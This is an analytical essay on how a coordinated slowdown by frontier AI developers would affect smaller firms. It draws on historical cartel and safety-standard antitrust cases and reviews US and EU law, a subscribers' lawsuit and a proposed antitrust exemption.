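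A strict law can create the market that outside firms lack. In 1970, Congress required carmakers to cut some emissions by 90 percent. Three of the four independent devices in 1964 had used catalytic converters, which became common on American cars from the 1975 model year. Outside companies such as Engelhard and Corning supplied important parts.

The case offers little evidence about smaller carmakers. Seven of them weren't outsiders, since the Justice Department named them as participants in the agreement, though it didn't sue them. An outsider might have gained little by selling cleaner cars anyway. A driver who pays for a cleaner car gets almost none of the benefit, because most of the exhaust that driver breathes comes from other cars. But AI customers will pay a great deal for a more capable model, and a follower that offered one during a slowdown would easily find buyers.

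The settlement stopped the carmakers from sharing confidential information on emissions technology and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). By 1973 the states suing the carmakers said the companies were "competing like crazy". The 1970 law may have contributed more to this competition than the settlement did.

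### German carmakers and the size of a tank

In a similar case in 2021, the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen (including Audi and Porsche) had colluded from 2009 to 2014 on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the agreement.

The technology injects a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. The more AdBlue a car uses, the more pollution it can remove, but it then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each then knew that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required.

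Other carmakers remained free to fit larger tanks. But the Commission treated the agreement as harmful by its nature and so didn't have to measure the effects. Its decision therefore doesn't establish whether rivals such as Renault gained customers or whether suppliers lost orders. A company that made larger tanks might well have sold more of them without the agreement.

The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation: a standard filler neck for AdBlue, common quality standards for the liquid, and joint work on software to control the dose. A standard filler neck helps small suppliers because the same pump fits every car. AI developers could similarly agree on a common format for safety tests without agreeing on how capable their models should be. A small testing company could then serve all of them.

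### The cigarette advertising ban

In July 1969, Joseph Cullman, the head of Philip Morris, told a Senate committee that cigarette companies were willing to stop advertising on television and radio. They wanted Congress to protect them from antitrust law so they could stop together, because they faced a prisoner's dilemma, as AI developers do today.

Congress banned cigarette advertisements on television starting in January 1971. Unlike a voluntary agreement among leading companies, the ban applied to every cigarette company, so small companies couldn't use television to win smokers away from large ones.

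In *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991), the economist E. Woodrow Eckard compared the cigarette industry before and after the ban. Sales had been spreading across more brands, but after the ban this trend stopped and profit margins rose. In his view, television had helped newer and smaller brands become known, and the ban protected the established ones.

Shi Qi points out in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (2013) that advertising spending fell sharply at first but exceeded its earlier level within about five years, as companies learned to use other media. This casts doubt on the idea that profits rose simply because the ban spared companies an expensive contest, since they apparently resumed it in magazines and on billboards. Leading AI developers that stopped competing through training runs might likewise save money for a year or two, then spend it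 on something else.

The higher profits are hard to interpret because the ban also took most anti-smoking messages off the air. Since 1967, broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements had been required to give time to these messages. Their disappearance may have helped every company, large or small.

Eckard's result also concerns brands more than companies. The same six companies dominated the industry before and after the ban, and a small brand could belong to a very large company. Liggett is a better example of a small firm. It once had more than 20 percent of the market but only 2.3 percent by 1980, according to the Supreme Court's 1993 opinion in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson*. The ban can't be the main explanation because the decline began long before it, but losing television advertising made a recovery harder.

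In 1980, Liggett introduced plain, unbranded cigarettes that cost about 30 percent less than the famous brands, and its sales recovered. Four years later a larger rival, Brown & Williamson, launched its own cheap cigarettes and started a price war. Liggett sued and eventually lost. A smaller AI developer that couldn't compete on capability might also survive by charging less, until a leading developer decided to compete for the same customers.

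### Innovation when firms stop competing on price

Customers could lose more from slower innovation than from higher prices, but the evidence on how collusion affects innovation is limited and mixed.

The economist George Symeonidis studied what happened after a 1956 law led British companies to abandon most of their agreements on prices and output. Levenstein and Suslow report that he found research-intensive industries produced about as many innovations afterward as before. But those industries became substantially more concentrated, probably because high prices had kept weaker firms alive and some of them closed or merged once they had to compete. If the same applied to AI, a slowdown could keep more small developers in business without making the industry more innovative, and some of them might fail when it ended.

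In *How Does Price Competition Affect Innovation?*, Hyo Kang examined companies that US authorities had prosecuted for collusion. He estimated that they applied for more patents while colluding, and that the increase disappeared afterward. He attributed the increase partly to higher profits, which gave the companies more money for research.

Kang's findings don't establish that restraint among AI leaders would increase innovation. Kang could study only cartels that the authorities discovered, and undiscovered ones may behave differently. A patent doesn't always represent a better product, and a company may file patents to keep rivals out. Most importantly, the cartel members had agreed on prices but could still compete in research, whereas a mutual slowdown would restrict research and leave companies free to compete on price.

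Kang's financial explanation may apply better to outsiders. If a restraint raises the margins of firms it doesn't bind, as it did for some German cement producers, they can spend the extra money on research. But a slowdown in AI could also lower prices, leaving followers with less money for research.

Restrained firms may also leave good ideas unused. Levenstein and Suslow cite an argument that established firms in a cartel are less likely than newcomers to adopt innovations, so newcomers enter the market to exploit the ones the cartel has neglected. A follower could likewise exploit an idea that a leader had postponed. But none of these studies measures how much research outsiders do when the leaders agree to do less.

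### Which outsiders could expand

The cases differ most in whether outsiders could expand and whether the restraint bound them too:

| Restraint | Could outsiders expand? | Did it bind them? | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| American salt cartels | Yes | No | They undermined each agreement within a year or two |
| Shipping cartels | If they could survive a price war | No | Some won a place, but weaker ones often failed |
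| German cement cartel | Partly | No | Some charged higher prices, while payments to traders discouraged imports |
| OPEC cuts during the shale boom | Yes | No | Shale producers grew quickly |
| OPEC+ cuts in 2023 | Less than before | No | Traders expected little growth |
| American pollution controls | Device makers could not without carmakers' orders | Device makers no, smaller carmakers apparently yes | AMF wound down its project |
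| German diesel agreement | Unknown | No | The Commission did not measure the effects |
| Cigarette advertising ban | Not through television or radio | Yes | Smaller brands stopped gaining ground, and Liggett later cut prices |

An exempt AI developer with chips, money and a nearly finished model would be most like a shale producer during the boom. A developer that couldn't get more chips would be closer to a cement maker outside the cartel, which could gain from high prices but couldn't sell much more. Even that gain is uncertain in AI, because the leaders might cut their prices.

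If a slowdown law bound every developer, smaller ones would be in Liggett's position. They could still compete on price, but they couldn't use a better model to attract the leaders' customers. They may be hurt more than Liggett was, because a cigarette company barred from television could still advertise in magazines, while a developer that couldn't train a more capable model might have no good substitute.

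## How the legal form of a slowdown changes its effect on smaller firms

The legal form of a restraint can affect which firms it binds. The cigarette advertising ban bound small companies that could have stayed out of the voluntary agreement the industry had proposed.

An AI slowdown could take at least four legal forms, which differ in a similar way:

| Form | Who sets the terms | Effect on firms that don't take part | What a harmed smaller firm can do |
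|---|---|---|---|
| Separate voluntary restraint | Each leader for itself | Doesn't bind them | Almost nothing, because no law requires a company to keep improving its product |
| Private agreement | The companies that join | Can't legally bind them, but members might refuse to deal with them | Sue if members shut it out, or complain to an antitrust agency |
| Agreement under an antitrust exemption | The companies that join, within limits that Congress sets | The same, unless the exemption rules out boycotts | Argue in court that the exemption doesn't cover what the members did |
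| Public rule | A legislature or agency | Binds every firm above the threshold | Comment on drafts, lobby, or challenge the agency's decisions in court |

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Section 1 doesn't apply to a company that pauses on its own, because it has made no agreement. Anthropic's six-week delay was a pause of this kind. A startup that was counting on the delayed model has no antitrust claim, however much the wait costs it.

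Companies can form an agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight, asking them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had joined a conspiracy by going along with the plan, since each knew the others had been asked too. A chief executive's public essay urging rivals to slow down somewhat resembles that letter. But companies that merely behave alike, each for its own reasons, haven't agreed to anything. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff who can point only to similar behavior loses at the first stage of a lawsuit.

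Felstead applies this distinction to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone finds a way to make them safe. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and greatest if the companies formally agree to pause. An intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend than a formal agreement, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

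The companies can't easily design a pause that avoids this problem. Felstead points out that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that would make a pause effective would also prove that an agreement exists.

### Why a joint pause could be automatically illegal

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

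A few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means that a court condemns them without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

A court might disagree, because judges usually treat a restraint as automatically illegal only when they know that kind of restraint well, and they have seen few agreements to slow research for the sake of safety. The type of restraint would probably matter too. An agreement to withhold finished models from customers resembles an ordinary output limit more than an agreement to wait 60 days before using a new model for research does, since customers could still buy the model during the 60 days.

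The choice of rule also determines whether smaller firms matter to the case. In the five-firm market, output fell by 30 percent when the leaders cut back and the outsiders couldn't expand, but by only 2.5 percent when the outsiders expanded and a new firm entered. Under the rule of reason, but not the per se rule, the leaders could use the second result to argue that their agreement did customers little harm, which would give them a legal reason to want strong competitors outside it.

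### Whether safety is a defense

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete for projects on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defense, because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition leads to better results, and courts can't make an exception whenever an industry thinks competition is dangerous.

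This is awkward for AI companies, whose main argument for a joint slowdown is that competition between them is dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with a pause if it is triggered by a failed test and monitored, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. That seems plausible, but few company lawyers would want to rely on it. A company that loses an antitrust case owes three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

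The risk is greatest for a smaller developer that joins. Each member of an illegal agreement is liable for all the damages, including those from the other members' sales, and federal law gives it no right to make the others pay their share. Suppose customers prove losses of $200 million, which the court triples to $600 million. A developer with $50 million in annual revenue could in theory owe the full $600 million. A private agreement may therefore attract only the leaders, even if it is open to everyone.

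### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it lists agreements to limit "technical development" among its examples. But it exempts an agreement that improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and they have to prove that it does if someone challenges it.

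A slowdown could satisfy the last condition more easily if smaller developers remained free to compete, but it would be harder to show that slower progress benefits the people who buy AI. The European Commission's guidelines for agreements on sustainability standards suggest what it might look for in a safety agreement. The process should be open to all interested competitors, no one should force outsiders to comply, and members should remain free to exceed the standard. The German carmakers' case fits this approach, since the Commission accepted their common filler neck but fined them for agreeing not to compete on cleaner exhaust.

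A smaller firm in Europe can also complain to the Commission, which can investigate and order companies to end an agreement. A complaint costs much less than an American lawsuit, but an investigation can last longer than a generation of AI models.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

The first case about a slowdown was filed on September 18, six days after Amodei published his essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the companies made their agreement largely in public on September 12, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis each responded favorably to the essay. The subscribers claim that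 slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

As of October 3, no court had certified the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, as a class action, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

The subscribers will probably have trouble proving an agreement, because a friendly reply on social media isn't a promise to slow down and the companies have so far announced their delays separately. Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin working to provide confidence in safety. The subscribers could present this as evidence that he was willing to coordinate, but OpenAI could answer that he meant safety measures it would take alone.

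They would also have to estimate the value of models that no one built. In the accounting-firm example, the leader's model improved by 10 during the slowdown instead of 30, so the customer lost 20 in value. If the leader cut its price by 11 to keep the customer, the loss fell to 9. In a real case, the two sides would dispute all of these numbers, and the companies would argue that some of the improvement would not have happened even without the slowdown.

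Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* describes another suit, based on a different theory, in which ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration.

### Whether a smaller competitor could sue

The plaintiffs in *Buist* are customers. A competitor such as Mistral would face an additional obstacle, because US law requires a plaintiff to show *antitrust injury*, a loss that comes from whatever makes the conduct harmful to competition. The Supreme Court established this rule in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick had bought several failing bowling centers and kept them open, and nearby centers complained that they would have earned more if the failing ones had closed. The Court rejected their claim for damages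 because their losses came from increased competition.

In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), the Court added that competitors can't recover damages for a conspiracy to raise prices, because they gain from it. Each outsider in the five-firm market gained in this way, earning 225 instead of 100 after the leaders cut back, so none could recover damages.

A smaller developer that loses money in a slowdown might not have a claim either. In the example with scarce chips, the smaller firms lost money because customers got more and paid less. Under *Atlantic Richfield v. USA Petroleum* (1990), a competitor can't recover losses caused by low prices unless those prices are predatory, which roughly means below cost.

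A smaller developer would have a much better antitrust case if the leaders shut it out, for example by agreeing with a chip supplier and a large cloud company that none of them would serve developers outside the slowdown. The outsider would lose sales because it couldn't compete, and its customers would have fewer choices, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. No one has reported such a plan. But Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, and Google, which runs a large cloud business, signed the White House Accord, so companies with the power to cut off an outsider already meet to discuss safety standards.

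Application startups buy from the leaders, so they are in a better position to sue than smaller developers. Harvey, for example, could make much the same claim as the subscribers. But a startup may hesitate to sue a supplier it can't replace, and might leave the lawsuit to others. The law firms that buy from Harvey generally could not claim damages under federal law, which normally allows only direct buyers to do so.

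### The dispute over an exemption

An exemption would remove most of these claims, but the proposals differ in how much they would protect. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let Anthropic and OpenAI compare their test results. According to Law360, the request that the Trump administration called "moat-digging" would cover the slowdown itself, so the companies could also agree to stop training.

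President Trump was hostile to efforts to limit AI as well as to the exemption. Fortune reports that he called those efforts part of a "conspiracy", which went further than Andrew Ferguson's warning about companies that want both regulation and an exemption.

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. The Congressional Record for July 13, 2026, contains an amendment on the subject from Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican. It would protect companies that share information and assistance to deal with serious AI security risks, such as AI helping people build weapons, loss of human control, or AI improving itself dangerously. It would also protect companies that do so to coordinate delays or limits on the training, use or release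 of AI, if they first notify the attorney general of the risk and the scope of the restriction.

The amendment would protect a company only if it proved that it had acted in good faith and exclusively for security. The company would also need internal controls to keep the information from reaching, say, its sales staff.

But several details could hurt smaller firms:

- The amendment states that it doesn't permit price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. This statement covers only the part on sharing information about risks. The part on coordinated delays has no such list.
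- It protects coordination on limiting "artificial intelligence", without specifying that the companies may limit only their own. Members might argue that refusing to supply chips to a reckless outsider was a way of limiting its training. They would still have to prove that their only purpose was security.
- Companies would have to notify the attorney general but wouldn't need approval, and the amendment would exempt the notices from disclosure. A smaller developer might not find out about an agreement until it had already lost customers or suppliers.

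The amendment would also help leading developers defend against distillation. Its definition of unauthorized access includes systematic querying to copy a model's capabilities, and companies could share information about attempts that created a serious security risk or benefited a hostile country such as China. Two leading developers that compared lists of suspicious accounts would probably catch more copying than either could alone. This would mainly affect Chinese developers, but a small American developer listed by mistake could lose access to several leading models at once.

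Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, had similarly proposed in Lawfare in March that Congress model an AI law on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. The amendment takes some of its definitions from the cybersecurity law. But sharing a warning about an attack doesn't reduce what any company sells, whereas a coordinated delay does, so the exemption is a better precedent for the first part of the amendment than for the second.

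Others want to avoid a new exemption. Hanley and Rao intend their structure for safety talks as a stopgap until Washington provides "real leadership". Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more together than the debate suggests, because several existing procedures give them some protection.

Most of the antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 17, 2026) opposed having Congress exempt a joint slowdown from antitrust law, but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. The experts came from across the political spectrum, but the Chamber quotes only seven replies, so "most" may not be many people. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another noted that agencies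 can correct guidance more easily than Congress can correct a law, and argued that *Professional Engineers* may bar agencies from trading off competition against safety. A third preferred regulation, saying the major developers had shown that they lack the incentive to keep AI safe.

Several of the experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would currently sue over a plan they have described. Such a letter would give companies some assurance about the department, but customers, competitors and states could still sue, so it would do little about the lawsuits that Felstead expects to worry company lawyers. A letter would suit a modest project, such as a shared set of tests, better than a joint pause. The two federal agencies may also issue new general guidance. They have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors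 and asked for views on a replacement, and the Mercatus Center has submitted a comment.

### A public rule

Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution but unlikely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop work when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, companies that obeyed would not be conspiring. In June, Amodei proposed mandatory testing for several kinds of catastrophic risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

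If the slowdown is a public rule, smaller firms can object to a draft before the rule takes effect, and they can ask a court to overturn an agency's decision that is arbitrary or exceeds its powers. But they can't sue the leaders for lobbying for the rule. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, companies may jointly lobby for a law even if they intend it to harm competitors. A smaller developer that wants a better threshold therefore has to persuade the legislature, where the leaders can afford more lobbyists.

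A slowdown law can also include rules that help smaller firms compete. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that rules made in advance are likely to promote competition in AI more effectively than antitrust lawsuits after the fact, and that they can encourage innovation by companies that build on AI models. For example, the law could require leaders to offer a model to outside customers on the same day they start using it in their own products, which a private agreement among leaders is unlikely to do.

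### How a standard can exclude a newcomer

An industry body that tests frontier models could keep smaller developers out without mentioning them. Two Supreme Court cases show how private safety standards have excluded firms in this way.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes safety rules for boilers, and by 1971 most US states had adopted them as law. That year a small company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of a device that shuts off a boiler when the water gets too low. Hydrolevel's version included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the ASME committee responsible for such devices. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a time delay was acceptable. ASME passed the letter to the chairman, who answered that a boiler with a delay might run dangerously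 low on water. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the reply to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable for a scheme that its other members knew nothing about and that brought ASME no benefit. The Court reasoned that a standards body has great power over an industry and should have a strong incentive to keep its volunteers from abusing that power.

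*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the electrical code, another private standard that many governments adopt. The code approved steel pipes for electrical wiring in buildings. Indian Head wanted it to approve plastic ones too, and a panel of experts agreed. Steel producers feared the competition, so they recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. The members rejected it by 394 to 390.

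The Court held that Allied, the largest maker of steel pipes for wiring, could not escape liability by calling this lobbying, since the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result. But Indian Head won damages only for sales it lost because the private code did not approve its pipes, not for sales it lost because governments had made the code law. A smaller AI developer would be in the same situation if Congress adopted an industry body's tests. It might sue over the body's decision, but the more of its losses came from the law, the less it could recover.

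In AI, the equivalent of Hydrolevel's time delay might be an unusual design or published weights. If a standards body required every developer to be able to withdraw a model, an open-weight developer would fail regardless of what its model could do. Some members might support that rule out of sincere concern and others because it removed a competitor, as with the Baptists and bootleggers. The industry-funded standards body that Hassabis prefers would make such decisions, and the companies in the White House Accord might make them at their regular meetings. Even if the body's tests were voluntary, a bank might refuse to buy a model that had failed them.

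### Safeguards for smaller firms

Open membership would let smaller developers object to a test before it becomes a standard. It isn't enough by itself, because the steel producers used it to pack the meeting. A standards body could also give each company one vote and limit the leaders to a third of the total, with the rest going to smaller developers, customers and independent researchers. It should test any developer's model for the same fee, whether or not the developer is a member.

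*Independent appeal* would have helped Hydrolevel. By the time the company complained to ASME, the McDonnell & Miller vice president had become the committee's chairman, and he helped write the answer. Appeals should go to people who don't work for a competitor. The body should publish its reasons and rule by a deadline, since half a year is too long for a small developer to wait for a correction.

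A *ban on sharing prices or plans* is harder to apply to a slowdown than to an ordinary standard. Members don't need to know each other's prices, but they do need some information about each other's training to verify a pause. An auditor could collect the details from each company and tell the others only whether it had kept its promise. That would make it harder for the leading developers to learn each other's costs and intentions in the way steel producers did under the codes of the 1930s.

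*Public notice* of a slowdown would let outsiders respond. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers a model. When companies register a joint research project under the act, the government publishes their names and the project's purpose, and the companies face only actual damages instead of triple damages in antitrust suits. The act is meant for joint research, such as developing a safety test, and would be hard to apply to an agreement to stop. But Congress could require the same publicity for a slowdown, except for details that would help an attacker.

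An expiry date would force the members to justify the agreement again. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets companies make certain government-sponsored agreements for national defense. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and each agreement expires after five years. Five years would be far too long in AI, where a follower can close a six-month gap in a year if the leaders slow to half speed.

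However, a short term can discourage the newcomers it is supposed to protect, because they may enter only if they expect a long slowdown, as in the five-firm market. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a decision on renewal well before the end date. Smaller developers would then know, before paying for a training run, how long the leaders would hold back.
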